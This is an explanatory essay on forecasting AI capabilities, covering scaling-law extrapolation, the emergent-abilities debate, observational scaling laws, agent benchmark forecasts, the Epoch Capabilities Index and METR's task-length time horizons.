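Meta forecast how accurately its flagship Llama 3 model would answer ARC Challenge, a benchmark of multiple-choice grade-school science questions. It trained small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP and fitted a straight-line relation between their compute and their loss on the correct answers. It then fitted an S-shaped curve from that loss to accuracy. The flagship model used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3,800 times as much as the largest of the small runs, and the forecast was only slightly too low.

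Meta's forecast was good, but ARC Challenge wasn't a demanding test of the method. Meta could also fit the S-shaped curve to its older Llama 2 models, which were trained with much more compute than the small runs. The second step, from loss to score, therefore extrapolated less than the first. GPT-4 had already scored 96.3% on ARC Challenge in 2023, and a model of similar strength would probably land on the flat top of the curve, where a fairly large error in the loss would barely change the score.

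The second step has a further weakness on multiple-choice tests, because two models with the same loss on the correct answer can get different results. Suppose both give the correct answer a probability of 0.4. A model that gives three wrong answers 0.2 each gets the question right, while one that gives a single wrong answer 0.5 gets it wrong.

More recent work has tried to forecast performance from measurements closer to the task than the loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses earlier points in the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, to predict its ARC Challenge accuracy at later points. The typical error was 13 percentage points for a forecast from the loss, 7 for an S-shaped curve fitted directly to the number of training steps, and 2 for a forecast from a proxy, another measurement of the model's predictions. This is encouraging, but it is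 weak evidence about the next frontier model because it comes from a single small model whose training method stayed the same.

Forecasts of average performance across many tasks are more accurate than forecasts of performance on one task. David Owen's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (Epoch AI, 2024) fitted S-shaped curves to the performance of public models from many developers. To put the models on one scale, he replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss under a standard scaling law. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) summarize his result as showing that aggregate performance on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, is predictable, but performance on individual tasks is not. Presumably some of the errors on single tasks cancel in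 the average, which doesn't help someone worried about one particular ability.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Performance on some tasks looked impossible to forecast. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a typical chart, the score stays near random guessing through several model sizes and then climbs steeply. Wei and colleagues concluded that one can't predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

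*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring rule often creates the jump in performance. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it earns the point with probability p¹⁰. The table shows five models of increasing size.

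| Chance of getting one token right | Loss per token | Average wrong tokens out of ten | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0.89 | 5.9 | 0.0001 |
| 0.64 | 0.45 | 3.6 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Each model has about half the loss of the one above it. If loss follows a power law with no floor, each halving requires multiplying scale by the same factor, so the five models are evenly spaced on the logarithmic axis of a typical chart. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the first model to the last, but the exact-match score appears to rise suddenly. On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero and the next would get about one answer right.

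Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on arithmetic with OpenAI's GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly instead of jumping. Even the smallest models scored above chance when they kept the strict scoring but added more test questions. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities others had claimed on BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and an all-or-nothing multiple-choice rule. By choosing a suitable cutoff, they produced a similar jump in image models, which nobody had thought of as having emergent abilities.

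They didn't claim that real jumps are impossible, and several replies argue that some are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) uses MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese, to evaluate models saved at intermediate points in training. Performance improved only once the training loss fell below a certain level. The threshold remained under two continuous measures, including the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. If the same threshold holds for other models, a forecaster can use it to predict when they will gain the ability, but only after some model has crossed it.

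*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps in BIG-Bench. The statistic divides the total rise in score by a typical step between neighbouring models. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the rise is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the statistic is 8.5. This is below the threshold for emergence, although most people would call the last step a jump. The survey also lists tasks, such as modular arithmetic and questions about the periodic table, where it argues that the choice of metric doesn't explain the jump.

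*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models trained on addition that differed only in their random seed. Their results fell into two clusters, even when scored by a continuous measure, the worst loss on any single token. If frontier models behave the same way, the result of a single large training run could fall in either cluster, so a forecast should give a probability for each rather than an average that no run would produce. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also finds that several continuous measures change abruptly together. Neither paper shows how often frontier models show either pattern.

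Another reply is that scores do jump suddenly, but the jumps may not reflect new abilities. Lu and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), attribute the jumps to a combination of memory, linguistic knowledge and learning from examples in the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

The argument about metrics probably explains many of the published jumps in performance. Its help to forecasters is limited, because people often care about the strict score. A program with one wrong token may not run. Forecasters can predict the smooth quantity and convert it to the strict score, but the conversion magnifies errors, especially for long answers. A model that gets each token right 99% of the time gets a hundred in a row right 37% of the time, and at 99.5% this rises to 61%. A forecast that missed the per-token accuracy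 by that half a percentage point would miss the strict score by 24 points.

### Predicting one benchmark from others

Part of the problem is that researchers had few models to plot. With five models spread over many orders of magnitude of compute, a smooth but steep curve looks like a jump. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided this problem by using existing public models instead of training new ones.

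Different developers get different results from the same compute, so one curve of score against compute doesn't fit all of them. Ruan and colleagues put a measure of general capability in between:

capability = θ × log(compute) + ν

score = σ(β × capability + α)

Each family of models has its own θ and ν, which describe how efficiently its developer turns compute into capability. All families share β and α for a given benchmark, and σ is an S-shaped function. The capability measure is calculated from ordinary benchmark scores using principal component analysis, the method Nikolić applied to memorized texts. Across 77 models in 21 families, one component explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and three explained about 97%. Within a family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

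They fitted their curves to 47 weaker models, none of which used more compute than Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter version, and predicted the scores of the other 30. For two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the cutoff to a quarter of that compute because too many of the weaker models were already near perfect. On four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, scores followed a smooth S-shaped curve, and the fits to weaker models often predicted where the rise would come. They published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions held up well. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they also predicted how GPT-4 would do on tests of agents, which are systems that take many actions in a row.

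The method predicts a model's score on one test from its scores on others. To use it on a new model family, someone has to run those models on ordinary benchmarks first. A developer can use it to see how a finished model will probably do on an expensive test, but someone forecasting next year's models still has to predict the capability measure itself.

### Forecasts for three agent benchmarks

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of predicting the best score at a given time. Two predicted the score directly from compute or release date. The other four first predicted a general measure, either the first principal component or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two models' answers. They tested each method on 38 past models by fitting it to earlier ones and predicting later ones. The table gives the typical error for frontier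 models, as a fraction of the full score.

| Measure in between | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The two best methods use release date instead of compute. Release date reflects both growth in compute and better training methods, while compute reflects only the first. The result is tentative because few models were at the frontier and some test periods lasted only two months. But when Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all models directly from compute or date, compute did better, with an error of 0.102 against 0.146 for date.

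For their forecast, the researchers predicted Elo from release date and then benchmark scores from Elo, because developers no longer disclosed compute and almost every frontier model had an Elo rating. They made a "low-elicitation" forecast for a simple agent of their own and a "high-elicitation" forecast for the best publicly reported agents. For January 2026, the low- and high-elicitation forecasts were 54% and 87% on SWE-bench Verified, and 55% and 66% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. They forecast 0.73 on RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research and where 1 is the expert baseline.

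The record on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9% in February 2026, about 6 points below the high forecast of 87%, a gap within the method's typical error in the backtest. The forecasters had warned that their forecast might be too low because it left out the gains from reasoning models. The benchmark's faults complicate the comparison. The forecasters assumed that a perfect model would score 100%, but OpenAI's audit implies a fair maximum near 84%, so a model could hardly have earned 87% honestly. With the right ceiling, the same method would have given a lower forecast, perhaps lower than the actual record.

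They also expected a score of 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark a month before the central date.

Headline scores alone can't show whether the other two forecasts were right. The RE-Bench forecast extends a series of results from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, but Pimpale and colleagues didn't know the details of METR's agent. A high score from a much better agent wouldn't show that they had underestimated the models. On Cybench, they thought that developers had done little to tune their agents, so a high score in 2026 could reflect better tuning. Testing both low-elicitation forecasts would require someone to run the original simple agent on the best model of January 2026.

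The choice of agent can affect a benchmark score as much as years of progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple agent and 62.2% with the best public one. A formula that predicts scores from training compute can't explain this 29-point gap, because the model is the same in both cases.

### Better models from smaller training runs

From GPT-2 to GPT-4, each generation of OpenAI's GPT models used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for its first stage of training alone, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, although the exact figures are uncertain. GPT-5 was still better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, such as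 coding and search.

The explanation is how developers divide compute between pre-training and post-training. During pre-training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, and since 2024 it has included large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. Most earlier models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance, though it calls this a rough figure that varies with the benchmark. In its illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training can instead spend $20 million and $2 million, which reduces the total by a factor of about nine.

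OpenAI could in theory have applied the same post-training to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken more experiments, data and time than OpenAI had, with competitors ahead of it in coding.

GPT-5 doesn't show that pre-training had stopped working. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models released within eight months and used it to predict how much GPT-4.5 should have gained from ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 was on or above the trend. This is fairly weak evidence, since the trend came from Meta's models and Ruan and colleagues found that model families differ in how much they gain from compute. But it fits the view that more pre-training helped and OpenAI had found a cheaper way to get the same improvement.

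This kind of post-training couldn't keep delivering gains for so little compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that its compute grows tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months, and any further increase would then require a lot of additional compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra without a compute figure, so outsiders can't easily check the prediction. They would also have to agree on what to count, such as whether a smaller model's total includes the compute used to train a larger model that wrote its training data.

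Reasoning models also use much more compute when they answer, which training compute doesn't include. In ARC Prize's tests of Astra, switching to the harness that preserves the model's reasoning added about 80 points at the low reasoning setting. Scores can't exceed 100%, so with the Standard harness Astra must have scored no more than about 20% at that setting, compared with 62.7% at its best. More reasoning therefore raised the same trained model's score by roughly 40 points or more.

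### How far efficiency estimates pull forecasts apart

Forecasters often multiply the growth of compute by algorithmic efficiency, the rate at which the compute needed for a given level of performance falls, and call the product effective compute. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from 4x to 6x. Estimates of efficiency vary far more, from about 3x to about 60x a year, partly because they depend on what one holds fixed. A method that saves a lot of compute on mathematics may save none on factual recall, where Li found no improvement per parameter. Epoch AI's estimates of how fast the cost of running models falls vary in a similar way, from 9x to 900x a year depending on the level of performance.

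At 3x efficiency, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. At 6x, it grows 30-fold. After three years, the two forecasts differ by a factor of eight, which is more than twice the gap from the uncertainty in compute growth. (Growth of 4x and 6x a year would differ by a factor of 3.4.)

The gap in predicted scores should be much smaller if both forecasters fit their models to the same history. Suppose they agree that the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year while compute grew fivefold a year, and that the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. The forecaster who assumes faster efficiency gains must then conclude that each tenfold increase in effective compute added fewer points. If compute and efficiency keep growing at the same rates, both forecasters predict another 14 points next year. Their predictions differ if compute growth changes, and the last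 column shows what each would predict if training compute stopped growing while efficiency kept improving.

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Growth over three years | Points per year with no compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 15x | 3,375x | 5.7 |
| 6x | 30x | 27,000x | 7.4 |
| 60x | 300x | 27,000,000x | 10.0 |

If a forecast takes the efficiency rate from one study and the effect of compute on scores from another, the two can easily be inconsistent. For example, combining a 60x efficiency rate with the larger effect of compute that goes with a 3x rate would give a forecast gain of 29 points next year, twice the observed rate.

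The compute growth rate in this example should also be the rate for the models that set the records. Fivefold annual growth would have multiplied training compute by 56 in the two and a half years after GPT-4, but Epoch AI notes that most leading models in that period used less than three times GPT-4's compute. If compute for the record-setting models grew that slowly, efficiency and reasoning account for more of the past gains than the table attributes to them, and a pause in compute growth would slow progress less. However, researchers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods, so efficiency gains might slow if the supply of chips stopped growing.

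## Combining benchmarks into one capability index

The 14 points a year in that example come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Forecasters need such an index because an old model and a new one often have no test in common. The index estimates how each would have done on the other's tests. It builds on a framework called a Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks, which Anson Ho and others developed with Google DeepMind researchers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* described a first version with nearly 40 benchmarks. Anthropic calculates an internal version that adds its own benchmarks, according to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

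### Linking tests that different models took

The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. It treats a score as the result of the student's ability and the exam's difficulty, and estimates both from everyone's results. The version in Epoch AI's *Methodology* has three terms:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

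A model's capability is its ECI. A benchmark's difficulty is on the same scale, so a model with an ECI of 150 should score 50% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150. Each benchmark also has a slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.

A small made-up case shows how the linking works. Model A took only an easy benchmark and scored 80%. Model B took only a hard one and scored 40%. A third model took both, scoring 88% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. If both slopes are 0.1, the third model's scores put the hard benchmark's difficulty 20 points above the easy one's. Solving the formula for capability gives

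capability = difficulty + ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope

Model A is therefore 13.9 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty. Model B is 4.1 points below the hard benchmark's difficulty, which puts it 15.9 points above the easy benchmark's. So B is two points more capable than A on the index, although its score was half as high.

Epoch AI fits all the model capabilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes together, so many models link each pair of benchmarks, often through a chain of other benchmarks. If only one model linked a pair, any peculiarity of that model would distort the comparison.

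Epoch AI's example compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model at 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. On WeirdML the exponent is 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.37, which gives an expected score of 59%. On ARC-AGI it is 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.97, which gives 72%.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
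|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

(With the rounded slope, the formula gives 24% for ARC-AGI at 140.) The steeper benchmark is better for distinguishing models near 145, but it stops being useful sooner. Between 165 and 170, the expected score rises by one percentage point on ARC-AGI, from 98% to 99%, and by five on WeirdML, from 83% to 88%.

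### The Bayesian version

Until November 2026, Epoch AI looked for the single best-fitting set of values and got its intervals by refitting the index to 500 resampled versions of the data. Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, replaced this with a method that starts from a wide range of possible values and weights them by how well they fit the scores. The method then draws sets of values, normally 4,000, each with a capability for every model and a difficulty, slope and noise level for every benchmark. A model's published ECI is the average of its capability over all the draws, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th.

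Epoch AI calculates the index from benchmark scores alone, without assuming that newer models, or models with more training compute, are more capable. A forecaster can therefore plot the index against release date or compute without the circularity that affects compute estimates inferred from scores.

Real scores scatter around the formula's prediction, and Epoch AI describes the scatter with a beta distribution, which produces only values between 0 and 1. If μ is the expected score, then

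standard deviation = 2σ√(μ(1 − μ))

where σ is the benchmark's noise level at an expected score of 50%. Epoch AI estimates σ separately for each benchmark. With σ at 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50% and 6 points at 90%.

To enter the index, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% after Epoch AI normalizes them. Once a model qualifies, all its scores count, including those near 0% and 100%. The older rule in Epoch AI's *FAQ* required four benchmark results of any size, so a model could qualify with four nearly perfect scores, which provide little information about how strong it is.

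The formula leaves the scale itself open. Adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty wouldn't change any expected score, and neither would doubling all the distances and halving all the slopes. Epoch AI settles the matter by fixing two models in every draw, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (c − c_Sonnet) / (c_GPT-5 − c_Sonnet)

Here c is a model's capability on the scale used in fitting. The two anchor models have no interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. If new results widened the measured gap between the anchors by 10% and changed nothing else, a model at 170 would drop to about 168. A forecast that a future model will reach 170 therefore depends partly on how well Epoch AI has measured the two anchors, one from 2024 and the other from 2025.

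According to Epoch AI, the revision moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average, and no frontier model's score changed notably. The revision matters more for comparing two models, because one can now count the draws in which one is ahead of the other. By this count, GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. One can't calculate these probabilities from the models' separate intervals, because their score estimates share some errors. If a benchmark that two models took is harder than Epoch AI thinks, both deserve a higher score, but the gap between them may stay the same.

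### Scores that move after publication

Because Epoch AI fits all the scores together, a new result for one model can shift the scores of others. Before the Bayesian revision, for example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro went from 153.99 (interval 151.54 to 158.38) in an earlier edition of the index, used in Epoch AI's analysis of the speed-up, to 153.06 (interval 151.28 to 155.05) in the edition of 1 September 2026.

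The central value fell by 0.93 points, or about 24 days of progress at 14 points a year. That hardly matters for a forecast several years ahead, but it could change the answer to a question about whether a model will beat a record by one point. The upper end of the interval fell by 3.3 points, so someone who trusted the first edition's interval would have thought a score of 157 plausible.

### The frontier trend

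Epoch AI fits its trends only to models that held the record for their type when they came out. In the September 2026 data, the slope of 14 points a year comes from 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, and the slope of 6 points a year comes from 10 non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

Learning to reason also brought a one-time gain that neither slope includes. The reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line in September 2024. Two models that Alibaba released in July 2025 show a similar gap, with the "Thinking" version of Qwen3-235B scoring 144.8 and the "Instruct" version 139.0. The next frontier model will almost certainly reason, so the slope of 14 applies to it. Another change in training methods could bring a second jump as well as a new slope.

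A prediction interval based on the old trend does little to account for such a change. For mid-December 2024, the non-reasoning trend has a 90% interval of 129.0 to 139.2. OpenAI's o1, released that week, scored 142.7. The comparison favors the old trend, because Epoch AI fitted that trend using models released up to February 2025, after o1's release.

The reasoning trend has already been tested twice. Epoch AI extended the line beyond its last data point, in June 2026, and calculated a 90% interval for the next record-setting model. For early September, the line was at 165.3 and the interval ran from 162.0 to 170.8, and Astra scored 169. For 9 November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, the line was at about 167.9 and the upper end of the interval was about 173.9. Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the upper edge.

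Both models scored above the line, which is weak evidence that progress has sped up again. Two results often fall on the same side of a line by chance, and the Bayesian revision came between the forecast and these scores. Epoch AI calls Fable 5.2's score a single data point.

The September line reaches 174 in about mid-April 2027, so Fable 5.2 achieved that score five months early. If the model is an outlier on an unchanged trend, its record could last for months. If the lead is permanent, adding 14 points a year to 174 gives a forecast of 176 for the end of 2026. The line's value for that date, 170, is no longer a sensible forecast of the record because a model has already passed it.

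Putting a forecast ECI into the formula gives a forecast benchmark score. The September trend has an interval of 166.2 to 176.4 for 1 January 2027. On a benchmark with difficulty 170 and slope 0.1, that interval gives expected scores of 41% to 65%. With a slope of 0.21, the range is 31% to 79%. The benchmark's own noise would widen both ranges. This only works for benchmarks that enough models have already taken, since nobody can estimate the difficulty and slope of a test that doesn't exist yet.

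### Telling the strongest models apart

Epoch AI's launch post calls the index "saturation-proof", because harder benchmarks can take over when older ones fill up. That is true only if the harder benchmarks arrive in time and enough models take them. In the September 2026 data, four of the strongest models are within 1.5 points of one another:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
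| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |

The intervals are about six points wide, so the models' order on this list means very little. GPT-5.1, which is close to one of the anchors, has an interval only 2.3 points wide.

*A benchmark is a sensor* estimates how much less precisely a single score measures capability near the top of a benchmark's range. In its toy model, a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. The post describes its curves as very rough, and the toy model assumes equal noise at every score. Under Epoch AI's formula, noise shrinks towards the top, so the uncertainty would be 2.3 times as large at 95% as at 50%, instead of about 5 times.

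A beta distribution can't produce a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI records perfect scores as 99.9%. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) objects that the index depends on this choice.

The value recorded for a perfect score can affect a model's ECI estimate. Suppose a model gets everything right on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21 and a noise level of 0.1. Its expected score might be 90% or 97%, which are about six ECI points apart. Recording the perfect score as 99.9% instead of 99% makes the evidence for the higher possibility almost 50 times as strong. This would barely change the estimate for a model with many middling scores on other benchmarks, because those scores also constrain it. The estimate could change more for a frontier model with only the four scores required for inclusion. Epoch AI's table for FrontierMath Tier 4 now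 shows a best score of 100%, so the choice affects the models that forecasters care about.

Faulty problems can cause a related error by making a benchmark look harder than it is. They keep the highest achievable score below 100%, as on SWE-bench Verified, and the index has no term for that ceiling.

### Several abilities in one number

A highly specialized model can be excellent in its field and still get a low ECI. Epoch AI partly addresses this with separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as the general one. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. A model needs results on at least two benchmarks in a field to get a score for that field.

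No single difficulty scale can rank ARC-AGI and GPQA correctly for both people and models. Most people solve nearly all of ARC-AGI's puzzles but do little better than guessing on GPQA's science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

Researchers outside Epoch AI therefore published a version with four abilities per test-taker around the end of August 2026. Each benchmark has four weights, which determine how much each ability counts towards the score, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The formula also starts from the score that guessing would earn, such as 25% on a test with four options per question. The test-takers include groups of people, ranging from average humans to committees of experts.

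The researchers named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

- Fluid intelligence covers abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. The best models have probably passed average humans but are behind experts. On a straight-line projection, they would reach the level of an expert in spring 2027 and that of a top performer by mid-2028.
- On scientific knowledge and reasoning, which includes GPQA and FrontierMath, models have probably passed every human group. The researchers caution that these tests reward broad recall more than the ability to do science.
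- Agentic capabilities covers long tasks such as those in SWE-bench Pro. Here the best models were just reaching the level of a skilled generalist in August 2026.
- The last ability, answering older question sets, is of no use for forecasting because nobody has run the tests that define it on current frontier models.

This version predicted held-out scores much better than a single-ability version did, which is good evidence that benchmark scores contain more than one kind of ability. Its forecasts are much less certain. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Repeated runs produced different sets of abilities until the researchers required experts to do at least as well as average people on every ability and nudged each new release in a model family above the previous one.

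Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those four, frontier models are still below average humans on fluid intelligence. The four-ability version is therefore a good reason to ask which tasks a forecast covers, but its dates for when models pass human groups deserve little weight.

A single index remains reasonable for comparing models, since Ruan and colleagues found that one component explained most of the variation in the benchmark scores they studied. The remaining variation could matter a great deal for a forecast about one kind of work.

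### What a point is worth

Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 on its capability index is as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of such steps comes from the modelling assumptions. The same is true of IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same gain in intelligence as going from 115 to 130.

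The objection is mathematically correct. Squaring every model's capability and adjusting every benchmark's curve to match would leave the expected scores exactly the same. The models would keep their order, but a straight trend would become an accelerating one. The data can't show which scale is right, so "linear progress" results partly from choosing one particular form of S-shaped curve.

A sudden change of pace is harder to attribute to the choice of scale than a gradual one. Smoothly stretching a scale can make steady progress look like gradual acceleration, but it can't create a sharp bend on a particular date. It is unclear, though, how sharp the 2024 bend was. Epoch AI's earlier analysis found a 90% acceleration and dated it to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models.

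The same critique suggests that the acceleration may be an artefact of measurement, since people choose benchmarks according to what models can do. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* makes the narrower concession that progress may have sped up less outside programming, mathematics and other tasks with easily checked answers, to which developers can easily apply reinforcement learning. Developers can also train for the benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the frontier than they are.

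A higher ECI also doesn't mean that a model can do a particular job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of the six models tested on Epoch's own work tasks, including the two with the highest ECI, met its standard for an employee. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. If that still held, a gain of 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months.

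## Forecasting from the length of tasks that models can complete

The time horizon expresses a model's ability in hours of human work, which are easier to picture than points on an index. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may need much less time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the current estimates. These mostly concern software work, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do any two-hour job.

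### How METR calculates a horizon

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the measure with other METR researchers. They timed people with relevant expertise on 66 short tasks that take 1 to 30 seconds, on a set of software tasks called HCAST, and on RE-Bench, which gives experts a full working day to make progress on a research problem. No single benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, but measuring tasks in human time puts all three sets on one scale.

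METR then runs a model on each task, usually six times, and fits an S-shaped curve to its successes:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the 50% horizon, because the chance of success is exactly one half when t equals h. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the 80% horizon:

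80% horizon = h / 2^(1.39/β)

If β is 0.5, the 80% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon. A model that succeeds at 50% of 320-minute tasks would succeed at 80% of 47-minute tasks. If β is the same for every model, both horizons double at the same rate.

The 50% horizon has grown from minutes to many hours in three years. Most of the figures below come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

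| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

(The figure for Opus 4.5 predates a correction that METR made in March 2026.)

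### Which trend to extend

To forecast from this series, one picks a starting point and a doubling time:

future horizon = present horizon × 2^(days ahead / doubling time)

The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and recalculated the trend. The table starts from Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025 and shows what the horizon would be a year later at each published rate.

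| Doubling time | Models behind the estimate | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | Roughly the original seven-month trend | 18.1 hours |
| 196.5 days | Since 2019, new tasks | 19.3 hours |
| 130.8 days | Since 2023, new tasks | 36.9 hours |
| 118 days | Since 2024, original tasks | 45.5 hours |
| 3.5 months | 2025 only | 57.4 hours |
| 89 days | Since 2024, new tasks | 91.5 hours |

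The fastest trend gives a forecast five times as high as the slowest from the same starting point. After two years, the forecasts would differ by a factor of more than 25.

A short fitting period reflects a change of pace sooner, but it includes fewer models and gives more weight to any error in measuring the latest ones. Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which set the next record, about two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By then the 207-day trend had reached 6.9 hours and the 89-day trend 9.6 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, above both trends, but its 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours included both, so the new record did little to show which fitting period was better.

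There is also some reason to distrust a trend that starts in 2024. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for models by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refits the data for 228 tasks and 26 models without that assumption. It finds that difficulty for models hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

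Models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 and o1. After o1, the horizon doubled three times in just under a year, from 40 minutes to 320, or about once every 118 days. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, but growth seems to have stayed fast after the easy stretch, though somewhat slower than one doubling every 89 days.

### What the corrections changed

On 3 March 2026, METR fixed a bug in its statistical model. The fix lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is 0.32 of a doubling, which equals about 29 days of progress if horizons double every 89 days, or about 67 days if they double every 207 days.

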